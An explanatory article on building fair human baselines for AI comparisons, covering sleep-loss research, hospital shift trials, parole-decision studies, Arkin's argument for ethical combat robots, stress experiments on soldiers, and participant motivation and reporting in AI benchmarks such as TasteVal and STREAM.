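√(30 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2.2

In a group whose scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 5.5, the same fall of 5.6 answers would give an effect size of only about 1.

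Small studies also tend to overestimate effects when journals prefer significant results. The studies that Lim and Dinges combined had 21 participants on average. If 21 people take a test both rested and tired, the average change must be at least about 0.46 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect on reasoning is 0.125, a study that size can reach significance only by overestimating it more than threefold. Lim and Dinges asked sleep laboratories for unpublished data and found very little, so they doubt that this problem seriously distorts their averages. It is still a good reason to distrust a single small study.

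Other small studies have found much smaller effects. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, young adults' reactions on the vigilance task slowed by 0.45 standard deviations after sleep loss, but their lapses didn't increase. A vendor who quoted the athletes' 23% drop as the effect of tiredness in a benefits office would be relying on results from 24 people doing a very different job.

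### When shorter shifts did and did not reduce errors

Hospital trials offer better evidence about real work because they have changed people's schedules and counted their mistakes. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, with one that removed those shifts and reduced weekly hours. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one. An AI that made 120 would make about 12% fewer errors than interns on the traditional schedule, but about 20% more than interns on the shorter one.

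ROSTERS, a larger trial with the same lead author, produced the opposite result. Its report, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), covers six paediatric intensive care units that used both kinds of schedule at different times. Resident physicians made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days when no shift exceeded 16 hours, compared with 79.0 when they worked shifts of 24 hours or more. With shorter shifts, errors were lower at one unit, similar at two and higher at three.

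Workload is the most likely reason that physicians made more errors on the shorter shifts. They had an average of 8.8 patients each on those shifts, 31% more than the 6.7 they had on the longer ones. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per physician, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. But the trial randomised only the schedules, not the workloads, so the adjustment can't prove that workload was the cause. For example, shorter shifts also mean more handovers, which some units may have managed better than others.

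Neither trial isolates the effect of sleep, because a new schedule changes several things at once. But each measures how people perform under a particular schedule, which is what a hospital needs for a status-quo baseline. Rested physicians with too many patients do not provide a capable-human baseline, because that baseline also assumes good working conditions.

### The parole judges

Long sessions might wear people down even when they have slept well. The best-known evidence for this idea, often called decision fatigue, comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), in which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 parole rulings in Israel. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Taken at face value, this would be a strong argument for using an AI, which never gets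 tired or hungry.

But prisoners did not appear in random order. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. The success rate would therefore fall before each break even if the judges did not get tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

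In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), Glöckner added a statistical objection. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. A judge who has six minutes left before a break and can tell roughly how long the next case will take might therefore hear a likely refusal but leave a likely approval until after the break. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce part of the decline, and he concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect.

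Even a real decline in parole approvals would not prove that the judges were getting worse. The parole study had no reference standard, so nobody can tell whether the judges were too harsh before the break or too lenient after it. The study is therefore weak support for a claim that an AI would decide more accurately.

### How many decisions must be made tired

In the benefits office, where staff are right in 90% of cases when rested and 80% when tired, an AI that is right in 85% is ahead only if tired staff make more than half the decisions. The same calculation works for any three figures. If rested people are right in *R* percent of cases, tired people in *T* percent and the AI in *A* percent, and tired people make a share *t* of the decisions, the human average is

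*R* − (*R* − *T*)*t*

and the AI is ahead when

*t* > (*R* − *A*) / (*R* − *T*)

The result depends heavily on how much tiredness lowers accuracy. The example's 10-point drop, an effect size of 1, is larger than the average effect Lim and Dinges found for any type of task. The next table keeps the example's standard deviation of 10 points and shows how the result would change if sleep loss harmed casework as much as it harms different laboratory tasks.

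| Assumed effect of tiredness | Accuracy when tired | Share of tired decisions above which the AI is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 80.0% | 50% |
| Same as simple attention | 82.4% | 66% |
| Same as working memory | 84.5% | 90% |
| Same as complex attention | 85.2% | The AI is never ahead |
| Same as reasoning | 88.8% | The AI is never ahead |

These conversions are rough. Casework combines careful reading with applying rules, so it probably belongs between attention and reasoning. Most caseworkers also haven't missed a whole night's sleep, although weeks of short nights can harm their attention to a similar degree. The table is mainly useful for checking claims. If someone says that an AI beats a tired workforce at a task that is mostly reasoning, they need direct evidence that tiredness lowers accuracy on that task by enough to matter.

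Uncertainty about the AI's accuracy also has a large effect on the break-even share. Even a test on 1,000 cases only narrows the accuracy to between about 83% and 87%, so with the original figures for staff, the break-even share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

The formula also assumes that rested and tired staff handle similar cases. If the night shift receives more emergencies, its lower accuracy is partly due to harder cases, and the AI would probably do worse on those too.

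### Resting people instead

The obvious reply to an AI vendor is to let tired staff rest, and the benefits office wouldn't need to eliminate tiredness to match the AI. If tired staff now handle 70% of files, people would match the AI once that share fell to 50%, which means having rested staff make two-sevenths of the decisions that tired staff make now.

Even a nap can help. In the study by Saddoud and colleagues, a 45-minute afternoon nap restored 2.6 of the 5.6 correct answers that the athletes had lost. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, a seven-week study of 32 volunteers, reports that habitual naps helped people with the sleep debt of an ordinary working week. Naps would cost less than a new roster, but neither study shows that they would make office decisions more accurate.

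ROSTERS suggests that shorter shifts can fail if nobody hires more staff. Suppose the office cuts every shift by a fifth and keeps the same number of caseworkers. Each of them must then handle 25% more files per hour. If hurrying lowers rested staff's accuracy by six points, the office will decide 84% of cases correctly, which is one point better than before but still one point below the AI. With enough extra staff to keep the pace unchanged, accuracy would reach 90%, and the office would have to decide whether being five points more accurate than the AI was worth the extra salaries.

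Introducing the AI can also turn a job that takes a good deal of reasoning into one that is mostly monitoring, as when caseworkers stop deciding files and spend their shifts checking the AI's decisions. Long, monotonous monitoring relies on sustained attention, which sleep loss damages most. A tired person might therefore be worse at checking decisions than at making them, so an office that plans to rely on human checks should test its checkers late in a shift as well as at the start.

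### Finding out how many decisions are made tired

Sleep surveys give only a rough idea of *t*, the proportion of decisions made by tired people. Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least a third of adults worldwide sleep less than the recommended seven hours. *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults* cites a large US survey in which 11.8% of respondents averaged less than five hours. The proportion of people who count as tired therefore depends on the cutoff, and it can differ from the proportion of decisions they make. If 30% of caseworkers are short of sleep but they work the longest shifts and handle 45% of files, *t* is 45%.

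An office can get a better estimate by matching the time of each decision to its staff rosters, which show how long the person had been on shift and how many nights they had worked in a row. Rosters don't show how much people slept. For that, a sample of staff could wear wrist activity monitors for a few weeks, as Schlitter and colleagues' participants did, and take short vigilance tests at work. Asking staff how tired they feel would be easier, but it would probably miss many who have been short of sleep for weeks.

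The office also has to measure how accuracy changes with tiredness. It should assign files at random across shifts and hours, so that it doesn't mistake an effect of case order for an effect of fatigue, as may have happened with the parole judges. A senior panel could then decide a sample of the files again without knowing who had handled them or when. Comparing accuracy across several levels of sleep and time awake would be more informative than sorting people into "rested" and "tired", because impairment builds up gradually.

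An office that only wants to know whether the AI would beat its current practice can skip most of this work. A random sample of all its decisions, taken from every shift and time of year, will include tired decisions about as often as they occur. If the panel checked 1,000 of them and found 83% correct, the 95% interval would be about 81% to 85%. The office needs to know the share of tired decisions only if it wants to predict the effect of better rest, or to give the AI just the files that would otherwise go to tired staff.

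## Judging claims about decisions under combat stress

Combat adds danger, anger, hunger and hard physical work to lost sleep. We might expect people to make their worst decisions under these conditions, and some roboticists have argued that machines could do better. Judging that claim requires a human baseline for lawful decisions in battle, which nobody has measured.

### Arkin's case for machines

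Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of the claim while doing research for the US Army. In *Ethical robots in warfare* (Arkin, 2009), he argued that engineers could build robots that show no fear, anger, frustration or desire for revenge. He thought such robots would ultimately behave more humanely than people in battle, and he called "ultimately" the key word.

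Arkin set out the argument more fully in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. The laws of war require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. He expects machines to follow these rules imperfectly, but better than soldiers "under comparable circumstances", and so to save civilian lives.

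Arkin gives six reasons why machines might do better. Some would also apply to a person controlling the same vehicle from a safe distance, so the table compares the two.

| Arkin's reason | Would a remote human operator share the advantage? |
|---|---|
| A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure | Yes |
| It can carry better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls | Mostly, if the operator can see what the sensors detect |
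| It has no fear, anger or frustration | Partly, since the operator is safe but can still be angry or tired |
| It need not twist new information to fit what it already expects | No |
| It can combine information from many sources faster | No |
| It can watch everyone's conduct and report violations | Mostly, since the vehicle's cameras would record the same events |

Comparing a well-equipped robot with a frightened soldier carrying a rifle sets the human baseline too low if the army could have a person control the robot remotely instead. But remote operators may have other failings. Arkin cites abuses involving remotely piloted drones and warns that distance can make killing feel unreal. An army would have to test operators to find out whether being out of danger improves their decisions more than detachment harms them.

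Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, replied that machines could not reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, and that no definition of a civilian was precise enough to program. He also argued that weighing civilian harm against military gain takes human judgement. Arkin accepts part of this, since his own list of unsolved problems includes telling combatants from noncombatants. Machines recognise objects far better now, but recognising a rifle doesn't show whether its owner is a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier trying to surrender.

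The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that people can't hand over their duties under those laws to a machine. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people. If a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers in a realistic test, that would weaken Sharkey's doubts about recognition but not the ICRC's objection about responsibility, which doesn't depend on the error rate.

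### What the survey of troops measured

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV). About 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels.

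The link with anger fits Arkin's theory, but it may not be entirely causal. Troops in the heaviest fighting have more to be angry about and may also meet more civilians in tense situations. Some of the survey's most alarming answers also concern opinions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41% of the soldiers and 44% of the Marines considered torture acceptable to save a comrade's life, but these figures don't measure how often anyone tortured a prisoner.

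Accounts of the survey also differ on how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Arkin reports that 45% did not agree that they would, which implies that 55% did agree. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the share who would report it at 44%, or 581 of 1,320 soldiers. Anyone using either figure should check the survey's original tables.

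A bigger problem for a human baseline is that the survey counts people rather than decisions. Warner and colleagues give 13% as the share of soldiers who had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property at least once. To turn that into an error rate, one would have to know how many times soldiers could have done so. If every soldier had *n* encounters with civilians and the same chance *p* of doing wrong in each, the share who did wrong at least once would be

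1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *n* is 500, a share of 13% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.028%, or one wrongful act in 3,600 encounters. Suppose a robot wrongly damages property once in every 1,000 encounters. A vendor could compare the robot's 0.1% with the soldiers' 13% to make the robot look 130 times better, but it would be 3.6 times worse per encounter. If an army sent out many such robots for 500 encounters each, 39% of them would damage property wrongly at least once, compared with 13% of soldiers.

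The figure of 500 is invented, and real soldiers differ. A few may commit most of the wrongful acts, and some may not admit them even in an anonymous survey. Correcting for dishonesty would still not give a rate per decision, because the survey did not record how many decisions soldiers made.

### How much an hour of training changed the answers

The human baseline can also change. A follow-up survey in 2007 found about the same level of misconduct, and the commander of one US division in Iraq responded by ordering ethics training for everyone under him. Officers spent 60 to 90 minutes in total showing their subordinates short clips from war films and leading discussions about them. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 from the same brigade three to four months after it.

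| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a member of their unit mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

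The fall in hitting and kicking was small enough to be due to chance, but the other changes were not. Everyone received the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Soldiers whose commanders had just lectured them about misconduct may also have become less willing to admit it. The drop in reports of misconduct by others is a little harder to explain that way, although soldiers also protect their friends. Warner and colleagues note that misconduct had tended to increase with time in Iraq, so time alone would probably have led to more reported misconduct.

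Even if only half of the improvement was real, it matters for Arkin's comparison. He wrote that it seems unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in battle, "even when trained". An army that can substantially reduce misconduct with an hour of discussion should compare a robot with soldiers who have had that training. The 2006 figures describe the status quo that year and set too low a standard for a capable-human baseline.

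Warner and colleagues also found that combat exposure was the strongest predictor of mistreatment among the trained soldiers. On their scale of 0 to 45, each extra point raised the odds of having mistreated a noncombatant by 7%, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not predict mistreatment once the analysis adjusted for combat exposure. But only 28 soldiers in this group admitted mistreatment, and eight of them had signs of PTSD, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

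### Exhausted soldiers lose attention before judgement

Experiments can control conditions that surveys can't, but most of them measure alertness. Harris Lieberman led two of the best-known. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* (Sekel, Beckner and colleagues, 2023) summarises their results. After 72 hours of training for the US Navy's SEALs, a special operations force, trainees' vigilance had fallen by 37%. After a 53-hour exercise, elite US Army soldiers did about 20% worse on reaction time and 40% worse on a memory task. They also got 7% to 15% fewer answers right on a test of grammatical reasoning.

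These effects are large, and the smaller effect on reasoning fits the pattern in studies of sleep loss alone. But the percentages measure different things, and a 37% drop in vigilance does not mean that a soldier correctly identifies 37% fewer targets.

Sekel and colleagues came closer to measuring decisions. They put 48 American servicemen through two days of physical work with half their normal sleep and half the food they needed. Before the stress and at its peak, each man worked through 18 realistic scenarios on topics such as embassy relations, human rights or training local people. He got a description and a video that sometimes contradicted it, then had 105 seconds to type a plan. Trained graders scored each plan out of eight, considering whether its actions were legal and ethical.

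The average score barely changed, from 69.0 to 68.1. The paper's abstract reports a significant decline of 1.7%, while its results section describes performance as stable. The results section is more convincing because the change varied so much between the men. Scores fell by an average of 12.5 points in 20 of them and rose by an average of 7.3 in the other 28. Those figures imply a 95% interval for the average change from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three. In the same men, accuracy on a vigilance test dropped from about 89% to 78%.

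Sekel and colleagues compared the men who improved with those who got worse, and found that the first group was fitter and reported more resilience. Some of that split must be luck, since scores vary from day to day even without stress. Practice may also have hidden a real decline, since no unstressed group took the test twice for comparison. The experiment is still good evidence that we can't infer a collapse in judgement from a collapse in vigilance, but it doesn't show that exhausted soldiers decide as well as rested ones.

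Legality was one of several considerations in the grading, so a clear explanation could make up for points lost to an unlawful plan. Because the paper reports only total scores, it doesn't show whether stress made the men's plans less lawful.

Passi, Lukander and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress*, found a similar split in 45 Finnish conscripts. One group slept normally, and the other marched about 30 kilometres through the night. Both then fought through mock buildings against opponents whose pistols fired marking ammunition. On a ten-minute vigilance test before the battle, the rested group had a median of one lapse and the sleepless group had a median of 8.5.

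The conscripts also took a test that Passi and colleagues liken to deciding whether to shoot. Digits flashed on a screen, and people had to press a key for every digit except 3. The sleepless group wrongly pressed the key no more often than the rested group, and the battle did not increase either group's errors. People responded about 38 milliseconds more slowly after the battle than before it.

Passi and colleagues suggest that the faster task kept tired people awake. Each session included only 25 appearances of the digit 3, so one slip changed a person's error rate by four percentage points, and the test could have missed a modest effect. The task is also only loosely comparable to shooting, because everyone can recognise a 3, whereas a soldier may have to decide whether a man reaching into his coat is about to pull out a gun.

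### Tests taken after the danger has passed

A military course in Sweden shows how a test can miss the effects of stress. In *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?* (Wisén, Larsson and colleagues, 2022), 53 trainees spent about 24 hours as captives of instructors who shouted at, threatened and interrogated them. The stress hormone cortisol rose clearly in two of the three groups. It was highest in the group that started the exercise short of sleep and food, at several times the expected level.

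Wisén and colleagues expected the trainees to do worse on three reaction-time tests immediately after the exercise, but found no significant change. But several trainees froze during the exercise. One was stuck for more than 45 minutes in a scene that people usually finished in under ten, even though the instructors gave him hints. He may have recovered as soon as the pressure ended, or reaction tests may not measure what he struggled with, such as remembering what he had learned the week before.

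Under either explanation, a human baseline measured after an exercise could be too high for decisions made during an attack. Passi and colleagues' result has the same weakness, because the conscripts took the digit test 10 to 15 minutes after fighting.

Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans tested police officers while they were under threat. Officers watched videos of suspects who suddenly appeared, either with a gun or surrendering, and had to decide at once whether to fire. In the high-threat condition, a small cannon could shoot plastic bullets back at them. The threat made officers more likely to shoot surrendering suspects.

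This is the best experimental support for Arkin's view that fear makes people shoot when they shouldn't. But officers who become quicker to shoot will also stop more attackers, even as they kill more people who pose no danger. Arkin cites a claim by the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall that only 15% of the Second World War soldiers he asked had fired at the enemy in an engagement. Historians have since challenged Marshall's methods, but if he was even partly right, soldiers also fail to shoot when they should, which reduces military effectiveness but can spare civilians. A robot's designers can trade one kind of mistake for the other by changing how certain it must be before it fires, so a comparison between robots and people has to report the rates of both.

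### Who is shooting can matter more than how tired they are

In *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance*, Koedijk, Landman and colleagues (2026) had Dutch soldiers clear virtual rooms that contained armed opponents and unarmed people. Fifteen were special forces operators, and 17 were specialists who support such units. All took the test once in the morning and again after a night without sleep.

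The operators shot an average of 0.27 unarmed people, and the support specialists shot 0.88. The operators also noticed and dealt with 71.6% of the places where someone could be hiding, compared with 56.5% for the support specialists. The sleepless night had no significant effect on either measure.

An AI that averaged 0.5 wrong shots on this test would do better than the support specialists but worse than the operators, so its maker could not fairly say that it "shoots fewer innocent people than soldiers do" without specifying which soldiers.

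The failure to find an effect of sleep loss is weaker evidence. Everyone did the rested test first, so practice could have cancelled out the effect of tiredness. The second test also took place in the morning, when the body clock helps people stay alert. With 32 people and few chances to shoot wrongly, the study could detect only fairly large changes.

Its rules were also much simpler than the laws of war. Participants were told to immediately shoot anyone holding a gun, so the reference standard was whether a person had a gun. A machine that was good at spotting guns could get a perfect score and still shoot a shopkeeper defending his shop.

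### Why combined stresses are hard to separate

Soldiers usually face several stresses at once, such as fatigue and fear. *Understanding stressors in combination* (Hinde, Wright and Walker, 2026) describes three ways stresses can combine. If sleep loss alone lowers accuracy by five points and cold alone lowers it by four, the two together may lower it by nine (additive), more than nine (synergistic) or less than nine (antagonistic).

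One of the reviewed experiments, on pistol shooting, shows how unpredictable the effects of combined stressors can be. Cold reduced accuracy by about 14% when people had been resting, but had no significant effect after exercise. When the air was also thin, as at high altitude, accuracy was not significantly worse before exercise but was 17% lower after it. Someone who tested only resting people would have concluded that cold impaired shooting and altitude did not.

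Most field exercises can't separate such effects because the stressors occur together, but researchers can sometimes vary one. In a Norwegian exercise, 24 soldiers slept less than two hours over 107 hours, and some received more than five times as many calories as the rest. The better-fed soldiers' physical performance declined just as much, so extra food alone would not have prevented the decline.

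Testing every combination of stresses quickly becomes impractical. Four stresses, each present or absent, make 16 conditions, so dividing 48 volunteers among them would put only three people in each. Hinde and colleagues recommend testing the same people in several conditions and concentrating on stresses that organisations can change, such as lack of food and sleep.

A status-quo baseline includes all the stresses together, so an army needs to separate them only when a vendor says a robot is the remedy. None of these experiments shows whether lack of sleep or the fear of being shot causes most of soldiers' mistakes. In *Army Announces Fifth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) Assessment* (Boyce, 2008), soldiers averaged 5.6 hours of sleep. If short nights cause most of their mistakes, more troops and better rotas might achieve much of what the vendor promises. If fear is the cause, rest will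 help less, and taking people out of danger may be the only remedy.

### The missing denominator

An error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the total number of decisions. Wartime records give an incomplete count of wrong decisions and almost no count of total decisions. Armies, journalists and courts investigate some killings of civilians, but hardly anyone records the times a soldier considered firing at a stranger and rightly held back.

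Suppose investigators find that a battalion wrongly shot 20 civilians in a year. If its soldiers made 2,000 decisions about whether to shoot, they wrongly shot a civilian in 1% of them. If they made 200,000, the rate was 0.01%. A robot with an error rate of 0.1% would make this mistake a tenth as often as the soldiers in the first case and ten times as often in the second.

It is also unclear what should count as a decision. A soldier on patrol may pass 300 people and seriously consider only one a threat, while a robot's software may classify all 300 several times a second. If its maker counts every classification as a decision, the huge total will make the robot's error rate tiny. A fair comparison could instead count encounters, defined for both soldier and robot as each time a particular person came close enough to be a possible target.

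Even the count of wrong decisions is uncertain. The laws of war judge an attack largely by what the attacker knew or should have known at the time, so a lawful attack can kill civilians and an unlawful one can hit only fighters. Counting civilian deaths measures harm, which matters in its own right, but not how often soldiers broke the law. Measuring violations would require a reference standard, such as a panel of military lawyers reviewing what each soldier could see, and investigators rarely have that information for more than a few cases.

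The atrocities Arkin describes are strong evidence that soldiers sometimes commit terrible crimes, and that anger, revenge and bad leadership contribute. They are a good reason to want something better. But they can't establish that any particular machine is better, because nobody knows how often soldiers commit such crimes, and the machine would have to commit them less often.

### Machines in the same battle

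Suppose a developer reports that an AI correctly classifies 92% of people in clear photographs as fighters or civilians, while a laboratory study finds that exhausted soldiers under threat get 85% right. The AI's seven-point lead may come from the difference in conditions, since the soldiers faced smoke, noise and an enemy, and the AI did not. The next table adds the two missing scores. All the figures are invented.

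| | Clear photographs, no pressure | Field conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 95% | 85% |
| AI | 92% | 80% |

The soldiers score higher than the AI in both columns, by three points in the first and five in the second. The AI appears better only when its 92% in the first column is compared with their 85% in the second. It would keep a lead in the field only if field conditions lowered its score by less than seven points. It's possible that its score would fall only to 90%, in which case it would beat the soldiers by five points in battle even though it did worse on photographs. But we can't tell from its score on clean data how far it would fall.

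There are good reasons to expect a machine to perform somewhat worse in combat. Dust and damage degrade cameras, jamming cuts off outside information, and intelligence reports can be wrong. Enemies who learn what a machine looks for also have a strong incentive to deceive it, by disguising fighters as civilians or making civilians resemble fighters. Arkin is right that fear need not make a robot ignore evidence, but a robot can still make a similar mistake, for example if it learned from its training data that men who run from a building are usually fighters.

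When an enemy uses deception, robots' errors are also likely to be less independent than people's. If a disguise fools one robot, it will probably fool every robot with the same software until someone notices and corrects the error. Soldiers share training and prejudices too, but they vary more. An average error rate measured before the enemy has found such a trick would not reveal the danger.

The mix of fighters and civilians in the test matters as well. Suppose the AI's 92% came from a test with equal numbers of each, and that it was equally accurate on both. In that test, 92% of the people it labelled fighters were fighters. In a market with 20 fighters among 1,000 people, it would correctly label about 18 of the fighters, but it would also label about 78 of the 980 civilians as fighters. About four out of five people it called fighters would be civilians, although its accuracy had not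 changed. Soldiers with the same accuracy would have the same problem, so the AI and the soldiers must both be tested on the mix of people they would meet.

A better test would give soldiers and the AI the same encounters, with actors who try to deceive both. Some soldiers would be rested and others exhausted, and some would control the robot remotely. The AI would have to cope with damaged sensors and false reports. Military lawyers would judge each decision on the information available at the time, without knowing whether a soldier or the AI had made it. The results would include every decision to hold fire.

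Such a test could measure how often each side made common mistakes, but measuring rare ones would take a very large number of encounters. If an AI makes no wrongful attacks in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show that it wrongly attacks fewer than one person in 1,000, the army would need about 3,000 encounters without a wrongful attack. The soldiers would need a similar number, and they would still know that nobody was trying to kill them.

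## Giving human participants time, tools and a reason to try

People who take an AI benchmark usually know that nothing depends on their score, just as soldiers in a simulated battle know that nobody is trying to kill them. Testers can't make a simulation dangerous, but they can give benchmark participants a reason to try hard, along with enough practice, time and equipment to show what they can do. If any of these is missing, the human baseline tends to be too low. It becomes too high if participants get help that people don't have in the work the claim is about.

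TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design, is a useful example because people and AI models followed nearly the same rules.

| | Experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field | No separate reading period |
| Computing time | 40 hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI | The same |
| Overall time limit | 120 hours | The same |
| Who ran the experiments | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same |
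| AI help with design and interpretation | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Attempts at each problem | At least two people, with the best attempt counted | Six runs, averaged |
| Average cost of an attempt | $9,123 | $282 for Claude Opus 5.5 |

### Recruiting and preparing people

Even people from the right population may click through a test without reading it. Kang and colleagues gave their online participants eight attention checks and kept only those who failed at most two. Of the 100 people they kept, 84 passed all eight.

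Suppose attentive people get 80% right on a test with two answer options, and one participant in ten guesses at random. The average falls to 77%, so the baseline is three points too low. Removing everyone with a low score would make the baseline too high, because some careful people are bad at the task. Testers should decide whom to exclude before they see the scores, and base the decision on something other than the test.

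Participants also need to practise the format. In TasteVal, an AI monitor rejected proposals that were too vague or that told the coder how to write the program. It rejected about 12% of the proposals in the best human attempts, compared with 2% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejected human proposals were too vague. Across all human attempts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten, which suggests the experts were still learning the rules during the test.

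Rejections used no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider them clear evidence that the baseline was too low. A practice problem would still have been an easy precaution. On a test with a tight time limit, the same learning period would have lowered the experts' scores.

People and the AI should also answer in the same format. Kang and colleagues first gave people two possible answers to each question, then gave other people the two to five answers used in the original benchmarks. Among those who saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time, accuracy on the same pictures fell from 73.6% with two options to 57.8% with the original options. Guessing explains most of the fall. Someone who knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 74% right with two options and 60% with four. A developer who gave people two options and the AI four would set the baseline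 about 16 points too high.

### Setting time limits and allowing tools

A time limit that is too short lowers the baseline, and one that is much longer than people get at work raises it. Testers can find a reasonable limit by piloting the task with a few people, then check how many participants run out of time. In TasteVal, the median expert worked for 67 hours and none reached the 120-hour limit. Their computing time ran out first, as it did in almost all the AI runs.

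If the claim is about a particular kind of user, the time limit should match that user's situation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of tests for dangerous knowledge, where participants should often have about as much time as a real attacker would.

Tools are harder to match, because an AI product may have web search or a calculator built in. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to have the same external tools, but they would also test an AI system with all its built-in tools, and they accept that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If the AI can search the web and people have to rely on memory, the result partly measures web search. Researchers have set the human baseline too low by denying doctors their usual reference tools.

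For pictures with small details, Kang and colleagues recommend letting participants zoom in, or else labelling the human score as limited by the display. Overall picture size mattered little in their test, where accuracy varied by only 2.7 points between images 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide.

### Paying for results

One experiment shows how much effort can affect a test score. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) gave 25 mathematics questions to 447 school students in the United States and 280 in Shanghai. The questions came from PISA, an international test that has no consequences for the students who take it. About half the students, chosen at random and mostly by class, received $25 in cash or a similar amount in Chinese currency, and lost a dollar or its equivalent for each question they got wrong or left blank. They heard about the money just before the test,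 so it could affect how hard they tried but not how much they had studied.

The money increased US students' scores by 1.36 to 1.59 questions (an effect size of 0.20 to 0.23), depending on the statistical adjustments. Shanghai students gained about a quarter of a question, which could easily have been chance. The journal version, *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), covers four Shanghai schools instead of three and reports the same pattern.

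The US students attempted about 10 percentage points more of the questions in the second half of the test. They also got about 4 points more of their attempted questions right across the whole test, so they were doing more than guessing at questions they would have left blank. Students near the US average gained the most. The weakest students attempted more questions too, but their scores barely changed, presumably because they didn't know the mathematics.

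An effect of this size can reverse a comparison with an AI. US students averaged 14.15 out of 25 on these questions in the official PISA tests, so an AI that scored 15 would beat that average. If payment raised the students' average by as much as it did in the experiment, their average would be at least 15.5, higher than the AI's score.

Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same extra effort on the 2012 PISA mathematics test would have lifted the United States from 36th place to 19th. Andreas Schleicher, a PISA official, told The Hechinger Report that he didn't think leaving out payments distorts international comparisons. The ranking estimate is the weaker part of the argument because it relies on students from only two US schools. But the experiment is strong evidence that some people know more than they show on a test with nothing at stake.

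Because the two countries differed, testers also can't correct an unpaid baseline by adding a standard number of correct answers to the score. Adding 1.5 would have been about right for the US students but far too much for the Shanghai students, who seem to have been trying hard already. Testers can only find out how a particular group responds to payment by paying some of its members.

Paying participants for their time is different from paying them for good results. TasteVal's cost estimate values the experts' time at $119 an hour, and the paper describes no bonus for doing well. Experienced researchers may try hard out of pride or curiosity, but unless some of them were offered a bonus, the study can't show whether one would have improved their results.

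The design of a bonus also affects how hard people try. A made-up example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* has experts earning $200 an hour, plus $50 for scoring above 60%, $100 for above 70% and $200 for above 80%. An expert who is sure of scoring between 71% and 79% gains nothing from one more right answer. The students in the experiment had a dollar at stake on every question, which gave them a reason to keep working until the end.

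### Recording effort and reporting it

To meet the minimum in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer must state how much time participants had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or specialist software. For full credit, the developer must also describe how testers motivated participants and how long a typical question actually took. The developer should mention any signs that participants were poorly motivated or didn't follow the instructions.

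The artificially low baseline that the standard warns about exaggerates the AI's danger in a safety test and its usefulness in an advertisement.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports by leading AI developers with the standard. The reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and all three omitted a few. Reports on visual benchmarks also leave out details. In the survey of 101 visual benchmarks by Kang and colleagues, 28% of the reports gave a human score without saying how many people took the test.

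Participants' reports of their own effort also need to be treated with caution. In the standard's hypothetical example, 14 of 15 experts rate their effort at eight out of ten or higher, but people earning $200 an hour have an obvious reason to say they tried. Time per question and the number of blank answers are more objective measures, though Gneezy and colleagues point out that these also reflect ability. A student may leave a question blank because they have given up or because they don't know how to answer it.

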